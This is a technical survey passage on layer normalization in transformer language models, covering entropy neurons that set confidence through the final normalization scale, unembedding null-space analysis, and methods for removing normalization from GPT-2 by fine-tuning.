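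Several normalizations in a row can amplify more than a single one can. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, bound the total amplification over L layers by (1 + 1/√ε)^L. Because this bound doesn't grow with input length, they conclude that no fixed transformer with a positive ε can answer yes to some inputs and no to others while keeping a fixed minimum confidence at every length. Even reporting the first symbol fails once the input is long enough.

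That result is about the limit of infinite length. For 12 layers and an ε of 0.00001, the bound on the amplification is about 10³⁰, which is too large to rule anything out at the lengths people use. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn to report the first symbol of moderately long strings. So a positive ε may have little effect on a given model, even though it matters a great deal in a proof about all lengths. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) warns that the way theorists model layer normalization can change their results drastically.

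### Training rarely finds these solutions

Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer to recognize parity, even with the same number of layers and heads as their construction. In the constructed transformer, a tiny change to just the weight that computes k/n ruined the predictions.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this fragility is unavoidable. They add 1 to the largest value of 1/√(σ² + ε) in each layer, multiply the results across layers, and call the product the "blowup". To compute parity on longer strings, a transformer needs either larger weights or a larger blowup. A large blowup requires a vector whose variance is nearly zero. A small random change to the weights is likely to increase that variance, which removes the amplification the transformer needs to compute parity.

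Kövér and colleagues strengthened this result for the case without ε. Almost every setting of the weights fails on sufficiently long strings, both at parity and at reporting the first symbol, meaning that the settings that succeed at either task have zero volume. Their theorem doesn't rule out deciding whether ones outnumber zeros, which transformers learn well in practice.

Short strings are easier. Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on strings of one fixed length at a time, from 4 to 30 symbols, and kept only the runs that learned the task. Averaged over 39 such runs on 25-symbol parity, the blowup rose slightly but abruptly when the loss fell to zero. It then grew exponentially as weight decay shrank the weights, offsetting the smaller weights. Across models trained with different settings, those with smaller weights had a larger blowup.

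These runs are good evidence that a transformer can learn to use the division to amplify small differences, without anyone writing the mechanism into its weights. But the models were small encoders trained on a task that requires responding to every symbol. When Hahn and Rofin let a model write out the parity of each successive prefix, every step depended on only a few symbols, and the solutions were no longer fragile, even at lengths around 300. A language model that reasons in writing can avoid the difficulty in the same way.

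### What trained language models do with the division

Most of the evidence so far comes from weights that theorists chose by hand, or from networks with no other nonlinearity. A language model also has MLPs and the attention softmax. It can compute a sign or an absolute value with a few MLP neurons, without rescaling everything else in the vector, so training is less likely to make it use normalization for this.

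Strong amplification also requires vectors of almost zero variance, which language models may never produce. In Orion-14B, the mean square was always at least 84,000 times ε, so the division amplified small changes by at most 1/290 of the maximum that ε allows. With an ε of 0.00001, that would be a factor of at most 1.1. This is only one model, but the residual stream grows with depth in others too, so strong amplification is unlikely in their later layers.

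Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of every size to work without layer normalization's division, with a small loss in accuracy. This is another reason to doubt that language models rely heavily on the division. The original models may still have used it, because fine-tuning could have moved a computation from normalization into the other weights.

Trained language models use the division in at least two ways. One is to produce the nearly constant vector at the first token, which resembles Winsor's stretching, where one large coordinate determines where a point ends up. The other, which is the clearest case, occurs at the final normalization, where certain neurons adjust the model's confidence by changing the scale that divides all the logits.

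## Entropy neurons, which use the final normalization to set confidence

In the last layer of many language models, a few MLP neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly change any token's logit directly relative to the others. They increase the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together and makes the model less confident.

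### Large weights with no visible purpose

Only the final normalization and the unembedding come after the last MLP. A neuron in that MLP with activation n and output weights w adds the vector nw to the residual stream, and multiplying w by the unembedding gives the neuron's direct effect on each logit. Most neurons raise some tokens' logits and lower others. For a few, the direct effect is nearly the same for every token, so it barely changes the probabilities.

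In GPT-2, entropy neurons have some of the largest output weights in their layer. This is puzzling because weight decay should shrink the weights of a neuron that does nothing useful.

Katz and Belinkov described these neurons in 2023 and speculated that they act as regularizers by adding a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found them independently in 2024 and named them "entropy neurons" because artificially raising their activations changed the entropy of the model's output more than doing so for other neurons. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many.

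Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how entropy neurons set confidence. To find these neurons in GPT-2 Small, they computed the cosine between each last-layer neuron's output weights and every token's row of the unembedding, then took the variance of these cosines over the vocabulary. A low variance means that the neuron's output weights align almost equally with every token's row. The researchers selected six neurons with low variance and a large weight norm.

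### How a longer vector lowers confidence

The mechanism has five steps:

1. The neuron becomes active and writes a long vector into the effective null space, the directions of the residual stream that the unembedding almost ignores.
2. The stream gets longer, but its product with the unembedding barely changes.
3. The final normalization scale rises with the stream's length.
4. Every logit is divided by this larger number, so all the gaps between logits shrink by the same factor.
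5. The tokens keep their ranking, but the softmax spreads the probability more evenly.

Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their logits differ by 4. If a null-space write makes the vector 1.5 times as long, normalization shrinks the gap to 2.67, which has the same effect as raising the softmax temperature from 1 to 1.5.

| | Logit gap | Probability of the top token | Loss if the top token is right | Loss if the other token is right |
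|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the write | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| After the write | 2.67 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 2.73 |

The write raises the loss slightly when the model's top token is right and lowers it a lot when the top token is wrong. In this example, it lowers the average loss if the top token is wrong more than about 3.7% of the time.

How much a write lengthens the stream depends on what the null space already contains. For example, a stream of length 100 might have a part of length 80 that the unembedding reads and a perpendicular null-space part of length 60. Adding 67 to the null-space part increases the total length to about 150. If the null-space part had started at zero and the readable part at 100, the same write would have increased the total to only about 120. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that the null space holds a substantial portion of the stream's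 norm, so modest writes there can noticeably change the stream's length.

A write that cancelled the existing null-space part of 60 would shorten the stream to 80 and widen the gap from 4 to 5. An entropy neuron can therefore lower confidence by writing along the existing null-space part, or raise it by writing against that part.

Dividing by a larger scale never changes how an RMSNorm model ranks tokens, but in GPT-2 it can make two tokens with close logits swap places. GPT-2's final LayerNorm has a bias that adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, and a larger scale doesn't shrink that amount.

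### Finding the effective null space

Stolfo and colleagues found the null space using a singular value decomposition of the unembedding, which gives a set of perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value. A write of length 1 along one of these directions changes the logits by a vector whose length is that direction's singular value.

The singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix drop sharply around index 755 and are close to zero from there on, so about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits. The matrix maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, so its shape doesn't require it to lose any directions. Training left these directions nearly unused for direct prediction.

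The analysis used folded weights and a centred unembedding, so a direction that raised every logit equally would also count as null.

All six selected neurons wrote almost exclusively into the bottom directions. This suggested a way to find entropy neurons in other models, by computing the fraction ρ of a neuron's output weights that lies in the null space:

ρ = |V₀ᵀw| / |w|

The columns of V₀ are the directions with the smallest singular values. Stolfo and colleagues used 12 directions for GPT-2 Small and 40 of 4,096 for LLaMA2 7B.

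They suspected that dropout helps create the null space. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, which encourages a network to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version trained with dropout had generally lower singular values, and the difference was larger for about the ten smallest. The comparison was controlled, but it covered only one small model and examined the null space rather than the neurons. Dropout may make entropy neurons more common without being necessary for them.

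### Ablation with the scale frozen and recomputed

If entropy neurons work through the normalization scale, freezing the scale should remove most of their effect. Stolfo and colleagues tested this on 25,600 tokens of web text. They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average and measured the absolute change in the model's loss, once with the scale recomputed and once with the original scale held fixed.

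The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer, but they differed substantially for the six entropy neurons. For some of the six, only a small fraction of the effect remained with the scale frozen. Direct logit attribution would therefore miss most of what the entropy neurons do.

To compare neurons, they computed the fraction of each neuron's effect that disappears when the scale is frozen. They preferred this to the absolute size of the effect through the scale because a neuron that strongly promotes one word also increases the norm of the residual stream, so it has a large effect both directly and through the scale. An entropy neuron has little direct effect.

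The neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest fraction of their effect on the loss running through the normalization scale. This held in GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The fraction was about 80% for the entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% for those of Pythia and Gemma, which must affect the loss largely by changing the logits directly. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and training settings explain the gap, but they did not test this.

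The same study also describes "token frequency neurons", which adjust confidence by changing the logits directly rather than through the final scale. They move each word's predicted probability towards or away from its overall frequency.

### When the neurons become active

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small is 11.2378, neuron 2378 in layer 11, which is the last layer because numbering starts at zero. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average value and measured the loss on individual tokens. With the cap, the loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose where it had been confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity limited the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern. Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging, and it matches the trade-off in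 the table above.

Hedging could be useful when text repeats. Induction heads find the earlier occurrence of a passage and copy what came next, which makes the model very confident. Stolfo and colleagues tested this kind of text by repeating 100-token passages. In the second copy, the model's loss and entropy dropped sharply, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

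They then capped each neuron's activation in the second copy at its average from the first. For 11.2378, this cut the output's entropy by up to 70%. The entropy was already low, so the absolute change is smaller than it sounds. For two other neurons, 11.584 and 11.2123, the cap slightly raised entropy, so in this setting their activity made the model more confident.

The same effect appeared in natural text, but it was weaker. In 1,000 passages that contained a repeated sequence of six tokens, capping neuron 11.2378 reduced entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 11.2870, was strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repeat. Copying is least certain there, because a second "Mr." may introduce someone other than the Mr. Smith mentioned earlier.

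To test whether induction heads cause this activity, Stolfo and colleagues disabled them by forcing them to attend only to the first token, the usual attention sink. Disabling the top induction head, in layer 5, lowered the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Disabling two more brought the activation close to its level in the first copy, although neither made much difference alone. Disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect.

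The neuron seems to respond mainly to repetition in the text. When the researchers replaced the top head's output with its average over repeated text, which removes information about the particular token being copied, the activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. But adding the heads' average outputs to the first copy of the text didn't activate the neurons, so those outputs aren't sufficient on their own. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads' direct effect on the activation was also small or in the wrong direction. Later components, including the MLPs in layers 8 to 10, probably convert the signal, but the full circuit is unknown.

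### The same neurons without normalization

Baroni and colleagues' versions of GPT-2 without normalization allow a more direct test, because their final scale is constant. The researchers ranked neurons by weight norm divided by logit variance. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons (1083, 1108 and 3144) ranked highest in the original model, in a copy with ordinary fine-tuning, and in the copy without normalization.

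They replaced all three activations with their averages on 1,000 sequences of text. In the original model, entropy fell by more than 3% while the loss changed by only about 0.1%. The copy with ordinary fine-tuning showed a similar but weaker effect. In the copy without normalization, neither measure changed.

With a constant scale, the neurons could not have any effect through the scale, so that part of the result was certain in advance. The experiment also showed that they had no measurable effect by any other route and that fine-tuning had not given them a new function.

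The neurons kept their large weights even where they had no effect. This is consistent with the earlier argument about weight decay, because fine-tuning lasted only 500 steps. With the settings Baroni and colleagues list, ordinary weight decay would have shrunk unused weights by at most about 0.3% in that time.

The weaker effect in the ordinarily fine-tuned copy has no firm explanation. Baroni and colleagues suggest their fine-tuning settings and a slightly smaller null space after fine-tuning as possible causes. Because the neurons had already lost some of their influence in this copy, it is the fair comparison for the model without normalization.

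In GPT-2 XL, removing the top three neurons had the opposite effect on confidence from the one seen in the smaller models. This could happen if the neurons write in the opposite direction to the existing null-space part of the stream, but nobody has checked. In GPT-2 Small, removing the top three neurons from the ordinarily fine-tuned copy brought its entropy to about 2.785, the same as in the model without normalization. The two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, so removing these neurons doesn't reproduce every effect of removing normalization.

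### Entropy neurons in newer models

Entropy neurons do not always have large output weights. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons with low logit variance and high ρ had smaller output weights than the rest of the layer, so the researchers selected neurons by logit variance and ρ alone. A neuron with modest weights can still write a long vector if its activation is high.

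Their experiment tested whether entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt. Each prompt contradicted something the model had learned, then left the same statement unfinished, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could answer from memory ("France"), copy the prompt ("Italy"), or give some other answer. They then replaced the entropy neurons' activations with averages and counted how many answers changed.

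In Phi-1.5, they ablated 12 neurons, fewer than 0.2% of the layer. Of the answers that had matched neither memory nor the prompt, 2.5% switched to copying, compared with 0.3% when they ablated random sets of 12 neurons. Of the answers from memory, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for the random sets. The total number of changed answers was in the top 1% of the random results for Phi-1.5, but only around the 91st percentile for Mistral-7B and the 92nd for Pythia-1.4B. Chance could easily explain the results for those two models.

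Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying. The effect is real in some models but very small, and the confidence mechanism probably doesn't cause it. The models always chose the most likely token, and dividing all the logits by the same number can't change which token is most likely. In Llama-3-8B, which uses RMSNorm, any changed answer must come from the neurons' small direct effect on the logits. In the LayerNorm models, the fixed bias added after the division could also contribute.

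*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for the confidence mechanism. It studied open chat models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, as they answered questions about a supplied text. In the three models used for ablations, replacing the outputs of the top five induction heads with averages typically lowered the activity of the entropy neurons, while ablating random heads left it about the same. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it.

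Induction heads therefore lower entropy by supplying the correct answer from the text, but they also raise it by activating entropy neurons. The first effect is larger, since ablating the heads raised entropy overall. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this makes entropy a poor sign of made-up answers, because a correct answer copied from the text can still have high entropy. They didn't repeat the ablations with the normalization scale frozen, so the effect through normalization is inferred from how they selected the neurons.

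Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, often changes the model's confidence. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether entropy neurons are responsible. They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar weight norms and logit variances. They concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

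The evidence supports only the conclusion that post-training leaves the neurons' output weights mostly unchanged. Du and colleagues didn't measure how active the neurons are. Post-training also changes earlier layers, so the same neuron could be active more or less often and increase the residual stream's norm by a different amount. They also considered only the quarter of neurons with the largest weights. If Llama 3.1 8B resembles Llama-3-8B, where entropy neurons have small weights, that filter would have excluded the entropy neurons. Comparing the neurons' activations in the base and post-trained models, and ablating them in each, would show whether post-training changes their effect.

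### Beyond single neurons in the last layer

Any component in any layer, not just a neuron in the last one, can lengthen the final residual stream by writing into the null space, provided that later components don't cancel the write.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* used a sparse autoencoder to find directions of this kind. Some of the autoencoder's features point into the null space, and ablating certain ones changed the output's entropy much more than ablating random features did. A follow-up intervention reduced this change, which the paper presents as evidence that the model adjusts entropy along these directions through RMSNorm. A pair of null-space features also correlated strongly with the model's entropy. Ablating other features in the same subspace had negligible effects, so a direction in the null space doesn't necessarily control confidence.

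The unembedding is insensitive to these directions, but attention heads and MLPs in earlier layers can still read them. Cancedda reported in 2024 that removing them from the stream at intermediate layers raises the loss by disturbing attention sinks. An ablation there can therefore change confidence for reasons unrelated to the final scale.

### How empty the null space really is

The singular values weight a write's effect on every token equally, but a prediction depends mostly on the few tokens that are likely. Suppose a write raises the logit of "cup" by 1, lowers that of "glass" by 1, and leaves 50,000 other tokens unchanged. The standard deviation of the logit changes over the vocabulary is only about 0.006, so the write looks almost null. But if the two words were equally likely before the write and no other token was plausible, the write raises the probability of "cup" from 50% to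 88%.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tests whether this happens in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen3 models. Xu replaced the part of the final stream that lies in the bottom 5% of singular directions with its average over many texts. For comparison, Xu changed the stream by the same length along random directions. Xu froze the scale in both cases, so only direct effects could appear.

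The changes along the bottom directions moved the logits less than random changes did, as their singular values imply. But in every model, they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much on average, because the two most likely tokens differ along these directions far more than two random tokens do. The result also held when Xu recomputed the scale.

Most of the extra loss came from about a tenth of the texts, where the bottom directions held an especially large share of the difference between the leading candidates. Removing this part of the stream caused little extra loss in a typical text. A null-space write can thus leave the candidates in the same order for most predictions but occasionally determine which of two close candidates ranks higher.

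This doesn't overturn the account of entropy neurons, because Xu didn't test individual neurons or GPT-2, where the singular values drop so sharply. The bottom 5% is also a wider band than the roughly 1% that Stolfo and colleagues used for most models, so some of the direct effect may come from directions outside their null space. Xu's result may still explain why freezing the scale removed less than half of the neurons' effect in Pythia, a family that makes up seven of Xu's ten models. It also means that low logit variance alone can't establish that a neuron works through normalization. An analyst has to ablate the neuron with the scale frozen and again with it recomputed, and check whether the order of the top tokens changes.

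## Removing normalization from trained models by fine-tuning

Researchers have removed layer normalization's division from trained language models by replacing each normalization scale with a constant and fine-tuning the model until it works again. An analyst can then fold each normalization completely into the neighbouring weights. Unlike a frozen scale, the constant stays valid when the analyst changes the prompt or removes a component, because the model uses it on every input.

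Heimersheim proposed a model with normalization removed by fine-tuning as a replacement for GPT-2 Small in interpretability research. It was meant to be about as capable as the original but easier to analyze. Heimersheim did not expect companies to remove normalization from the models in their products, where even a small rise in loss matters. Researchers have also trained tiny language models without normalization from the start, but Baroni and colleagues doubt that this would work for large ones.

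### The first conversion of GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small breaks if all its normalization scales become constants at once, so Heimersheim replaced them a few at a time and fine-tuned the model in between. Each replacement raised the loss, sometimes to about 20, but further training usually brought it back down.

Within each attention layer, Heimersheim switched off normalization for the values separately from the queries and keys, because the values tolerated a constant scale less well. The best run went as follows:

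1. Run 16 prompts from OpenWebText, an open re-creation of GPT-2's training data, through the model. At each normalization, compute one average scale for first tokens and another for all other tokens.
2. Fine-tune for 200 steps with every normalization active. Each step covers about 490,000 tokens.
3. Replace the scale at the first block's MLP input with its averages, then move on by one block every 20 steps.
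4. Do the same for the inputs to queries and keys.
5. Do the same for the inputs to values, moving on every 30 steps.
6. Replace the final normalization scale at step 1,040.
7. Stop treating end-of-text markers specially at step 1,060 and first tokens at step 1,160, so that each normalization divides all tokens by the same number.

The value inputs also used the larger first-token constant for end-of-text markers. Most of Heimersheim's runs took about 1,000 steps and about two hours on one GPU. They used about 500 million tokens, a small part of the original training data.

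The value inputs are probably so sensitive because first-token vectors are very long. Suppose the first token's vector is ten times as long as the others and a head gives it 80% of its attention. Normalization would shrink the value the head copies to an ordinary size. If an average constant replaces normalization, the value is about ten times too large, and the head adds most of it to the residual stream of every token that attends there. Queries and keys do less damage because the softmax keeps attention weights below 100%, however large the scores are.

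The best model without normalization reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.966 for a copy that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalization. On The Pile, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimated from scaling laws that a gap of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters. The two models scored 29.5% and 30.0% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their similarity is weak evidence that the models' abilities match.

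Removing many normalizations at once did lasting harm. In one such run, the loss on OpenWebText never fell below 3.1 again. Spreading the removals out as widely as possible avoided large spikes in the loss, but that model finished with a loss of 3.006, slightly worse than the best one. In both runs with a falling learning rate, the loss began to rise near the end, long after the last removal. Heimersheim couldn't explain this.

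### Extending the method to GPT-2 XL

Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, removed normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2. Heimersheim's original method also worked for GPT-2 Medium, but the gradients exploded in Large and XL. One cause was that the method measured its constants before fine-tuning. The model's scales drift as its weights change, so a constant may no longer fit by the time the method uses it.

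They replaced each normalization with

γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β

where σ̄ is the average standard deviation over all tokens in a batch, measured at the moment of removal and fixed from then on. Large models leave little GPU memory for data, so the computer has to process each batch in small pieces, and the average from a single piece could be unrepresentative. For Large and XL, the researchers therefore used a running average over many batches, with more weight on recent ones.

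The special constant for first tokens caused trouble as well. Baroni and colleagues found a bug in how the original code applied it, and fixing the bug made removal smoother. But dropping the special constant at the end of fine-tuning then almost always caused a spike from which the model didn't recover. Their final protocol has no special constants. Instead, training includes a penalty that pushes all tokens towards the same scale:

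λ × average of (σₜ − σ̂)²

Here σₜ is the standard deviation of token t's vector just before the final normalization, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target σ̂ is the average of σₜ over all tokens except first tokens and end-of-text markers. The penalty still applies to those tokens, so training shortens their vectors instead of lengthening all the others. The penalty fell quickly at the start of fine-tuning and made the main loss much smoother.

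The order of removal stayed the same: MLP inputs, queries and keys, values, and finally the normalization before the unembedding. GPT-2 Small needed 37 removals, made between steps 20 and 104, and then trained without normalization until step 300. GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, needed 145 removals between steps 50 and 722. The published XL model comes from step 800, so it trained for only 78 steps after the last removal.

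### How much performance the models lose

Baroni and colleagues compared each converted model with the original and with a control copy that they fine-tuned for the same number of steps with normalization in place. The filtered version of The Pile leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Version | OpenWebText | The Pile | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
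| Small | original | 3.101 | 2.845 | 2.790 |
| | control | 3.013 | 2.851 | 2.811 |
| | no normalization | 3.080 | 2.885 | 2.876 |
| Medium | original | 2.815 | 2.516 | 2.539 |
| | control | 2.739 | 2.575 | 2.572 |
| | no normalization | 2.764 | 2.658 | 2.635 |
| Large | original | 2.662 | 2.532 | 2.435 |
| | control | 2.624 | 2.623 | 2.507 |
| | no normalization | 2.638 | 2.750 | 2.516 |
| XL | original | 2.557 | 2.444 | 2.374 |
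| | control | 2.480 | 2.467 | 2.382 |
| | no normalization | 2.505 | 130.220 | 2.399 |

The control is a better comparison than the original GPT-2, because fine-tuning on OpenWebText changes a model whether or not its normalization is removed. All four converted models had lower loss on OpenWebText than the original GPT-2, but only because they had extra training on similar text. Their losses were higher than the controls' by 0.067, 0.025, 0.014 and 0.025, from the smallest model to the largest. A gap of 0.025 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 2.5% less probability.

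For GPT-2 Small, this protocol needed a quarter as many steps as Heimersheim's best run, but its gap to the control was larger on OpenWebText (0.067 versus 0.034) and smaller on The Pile (0.034 versus 0.050).

Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the gap, but it stayed about the same. They suggest that normalization gives a small, lasting benefit that training can't replace. In their account of the project, they say the removal procedure may also cause part of the gap.

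### Why GPT-2 XL's average loss is 130

The converted XL model has a mean loss of 130 on The Pile, far worse than the 10.8 of uniform guessing, but its median loss is 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Baroni and colleagues traced the high mean to three of the 10,000 test sequences, which must have an average loss of roughly 400,000 per token to raise the mean from about 2.5 to 130.

Two of the texts are a court opinion that contains a page-break character and a computer program indented with tabs. OpenWebText has no tokens for either character, so the model didn't see them during fine-tuning. In the program, the loss at the first tab was 51. Later it jumped to about 600,000 at a single token and stayed in the thousands or higher for the tokens that followed.

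Such a loss means the correct token's logit was about 600,000 below the highest one. In ordinary GPT-2 models, the final normalization prevents gaps anywhere near that large, but with a constant scale the logits grow in proportion to the norm of the residual stream. An unfamiliar token probably made that norm too large, and the error then compounded from layer to layer.

On the filtered version of The Pile, XL's loss is close to the control's. But the filter removes any text with a tab or the token for a blank line, both common in code and documents. Tabs alone occurred more than four million times in the million sequences that Baroni and colleagues counted. Only three sequences in 10,000 went wrong, so most text with these tokens must be harmless, but a user could not learn of the exceptions from the average loss on familiar text.

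### Fading out all the normalizations together

Kanavalau and colleagues replaced the long series of removals with one gradual change. In their method, each normalization computes a mixture of its usual output and a version with a constant scale. For RMSNorm, the formula is

g · γ ⊙ x/RMS(x) + (1 − g) · c · γ̃ ⊙ x

The gate g is the same in every layer and falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training. The constant c differs between layers but stays fixed once the gate starts to fall. The second gain, γ̃, starts as a copy of γ, and both keep training. When g reaches 0, the division is gone, and c and γ̃ can be folded into the matrix that follows. For GPT-2, a similar formula includes LayerNorm's centring and bias.

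The gate gradually introduces the error from using a constant scale. If a token's stream is 20% longer than the constant assumes, the next component's input is 2% too large when g is 0.9, 10% too large when g is 0.5, and 20% too large when g reaches 0. The weights can adapt to small errors in every layer before the errors reach full size.

To make the starting point as accurate as possible, Kanavalau and colleagues choose c by least squares. It minimizes the average squared distance between the normalized vector A = γ ⊙ x/RMS(x) and the vector cB, where B = γ ⊙ x. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

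c = (average of A · B) / (average of |B|²)

If every gain is 1, the least-squares constant equals the average scale divided by the average squared scale. Baroni and colleagues' constant is 1 divided by the average scale. The two constants are equal when all tokens have the same scale, but squaring gives long vectors more influence on the least-squares constant.

The difference between the two constants could matter in newer models. In a 1,024-token text where the first token has a scale of 10 and the rest have a scale of 1, roughly as in GPT-2, the least-squares constant is 0.92 and the simpler one is 0.99. If the first token's scale is 100, as in models with massive activations, the constants are 0.10 and 0.91. Least squares would then shrink every ordinary token's input to about a tenth of its usual size, and fine-tuning would have to adjust the second gain to compensate. Kanavalau and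 colleagues didn't test models with such extreme vectors, and they name outliers as an open question.

They tested two versions of their method. One removes only the normalizations inside the blocks. The other also removes the final normalization, which is harder because the model can then lower its loss just by enlarging its logits. To prevent this, they penalize the squared difference between each token's scale before the unembedding and a fixed target, recorded when the gate starts to fall. Baroni and colleagues' penalty is zero whenever all tokens have the same scale, however large, so it can't stop all the vectors from growing together.

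The table compares the methods on GPT-2. Each cell gives the loss on OpenWebText and then on the unfiltered Pile.

| Model | Baroni and colleagues, all removed | Kanavalau and colleagues, final one kept | Kanavalau and colleagues, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.080 / 2.885 | 3.058 / 2.838 | 3.069 / 2.833 |
| Medium | 2.764 / 2.658 | 2.755 / 2.594 | 2.772 / 2.625 |
| Large | 2.638 / 2.750 | 2.628 / 2.786 | 2.623 / 2.654 |
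| XL | 2.505 / 130.220 | 2.514 / 2.530 | 2.531 / 2.650 |

Neither protocol is clearly better on OpenWebText. With all normalization removed, the gate gave a lower loss for Small and Large and a higher one for Medium and XL, with differences of at most 0.03. The fully converted Large model had a loss 0.001 lower than the control's. But Kanavalau and colleagues took the control's results from the earlier paper instead of training their own, so gaps this small could come from differences in the training runs.

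On The Pile, neither of the XL models converted with the gate had the extreme average loss, so a model of this size can lose its normalization without failing on those three sequences. The gate may not prevent such failures in general, because one rare token in another text could still cause one.

A single gate is simpler to set up than 145 separate removals, but the experiment doesn't show that it is faster, because Kanavalau and colleagues deliberately matched the earlier timetable. In GPT-2 XL, the gate starts falling at step 50 and stops at step 700.

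### Fading out normalization during pre-training

Kanavalau and colleagues also used the gate while training small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models had eight layers and 1 to 30 million parameters. Normalization was fully active for the first 5% of training, and the gate then fell to zero over the remaining 95%.

When the final normalization was kept, the loss ended 0.7% to 1.5% higher than in ordinary models. Removing it too raised the gap to between 0.8% and 1.8%. Most of the gap appeared near the end of training, as the gate reached zero. These differences are several times larger than the variation among the six runs of each model, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

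Full removal was less reliable. One of the six runs with 9 million parameters ended with an unusually high loss, and the researchers left it out of their average. Without the penalty on the scale, the logits of fully converted models grew rapidly.

Removing the internal normalizations also made text generation faster. On one H100 GPU, the 30-million-parameter model generated 336 tokens per second with normalization, 383 with fixed multipliers in its place, and 397 with the multipliers folded into the weights, 1.18 times the original speed. When the model continued four texts at once, the speedup was 1.15 times. Larger models would probably gain less, since they spend a larger share of their time on matrix multiplication.

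### Instability and tuning

Conversion fails much more often than ordinary fine-tuning. In the larger models, Baroni and colleagues sometimes saw the gradients grow over several steps until the model broke, and sometimes saw the model break in a single step. They think both failures came from a mismatch between the constant and the actual scales.

Most explosions happened while they were removing normalization from the value inputs. The loss jumped most at the MLP inputs, which came first, so a large jump in loss doesn't identify the stage most likely to explode. In some runs, they could remove normalization from the MLP inputs of all layers at once, and likewise from the query and key inputs, but they always had to remove it from the value inputs one layer at a time. This fits the explanation above, in which heads copy an oversized value from the first token into many other streams.

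Larger batches and lower learning rates helped. Baroni and colleagues settled on a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for Small and Medium but only 0.0001 for XL. Finding settings that worked for the two largest models took many expensive trials, and the researchers often had to return to a saved checkpoint after a failure. Converting another model would therefore probably cost much more than the final run alone.

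### How the cost grows with model size

The successful runs themselves were cheap. The table gives the length of each run and the GPU time for conversion and for the control:

| Model | Steps | Tokens | GPU hours, conversion | GPU hours, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 157 million | 1.5 | 1 |
| Medium | 500 | 259 million | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Large | 600 | 310 million | 8 | 6.5 |
| XL | 800 | 413 million | 26 | 14 |

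GPT-2 XL has about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but needed only 2.6 times as much fine-tuning data. Baroni and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could scale to larger models. The number of fine-tuning steps depends largely on the number of layers and the interval between removals, and XL has only four times as many layers as Small. A wider model with the same number of layers might therefore need little more data, if it stays stable. Removing the MLP, query and key normalizations in groups could shorten the schedule further.

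Baroni and colleagues also write that the computation needed appears to grow exponentially, though they say they have too little data for a scaling law. Their GPU hours don't clearly support exponential growth. The hours rose about 17-fold from Small to XL, only somewhat faster than the number of parameters, and they aren't fully comparable because the two largest models ran on GPUs with more memory.

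### Attempts beyond GPT-2

In the first version of their paper, Baroni and colleagues concluded from the small losses that layer normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, added "Small" to the title and limited the claim to "comparable performance in these models". The narrower claim fits the evidence better, since the largest model they converted has 1.5 billion parameters and dates from 2019.

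Baroni and colleagues began to adapt their method to the Pythia models but ran out of time. One open question in the slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* is whether removal works "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)". This could mean they have since converted a Pythia model, but the slides give no results for one.

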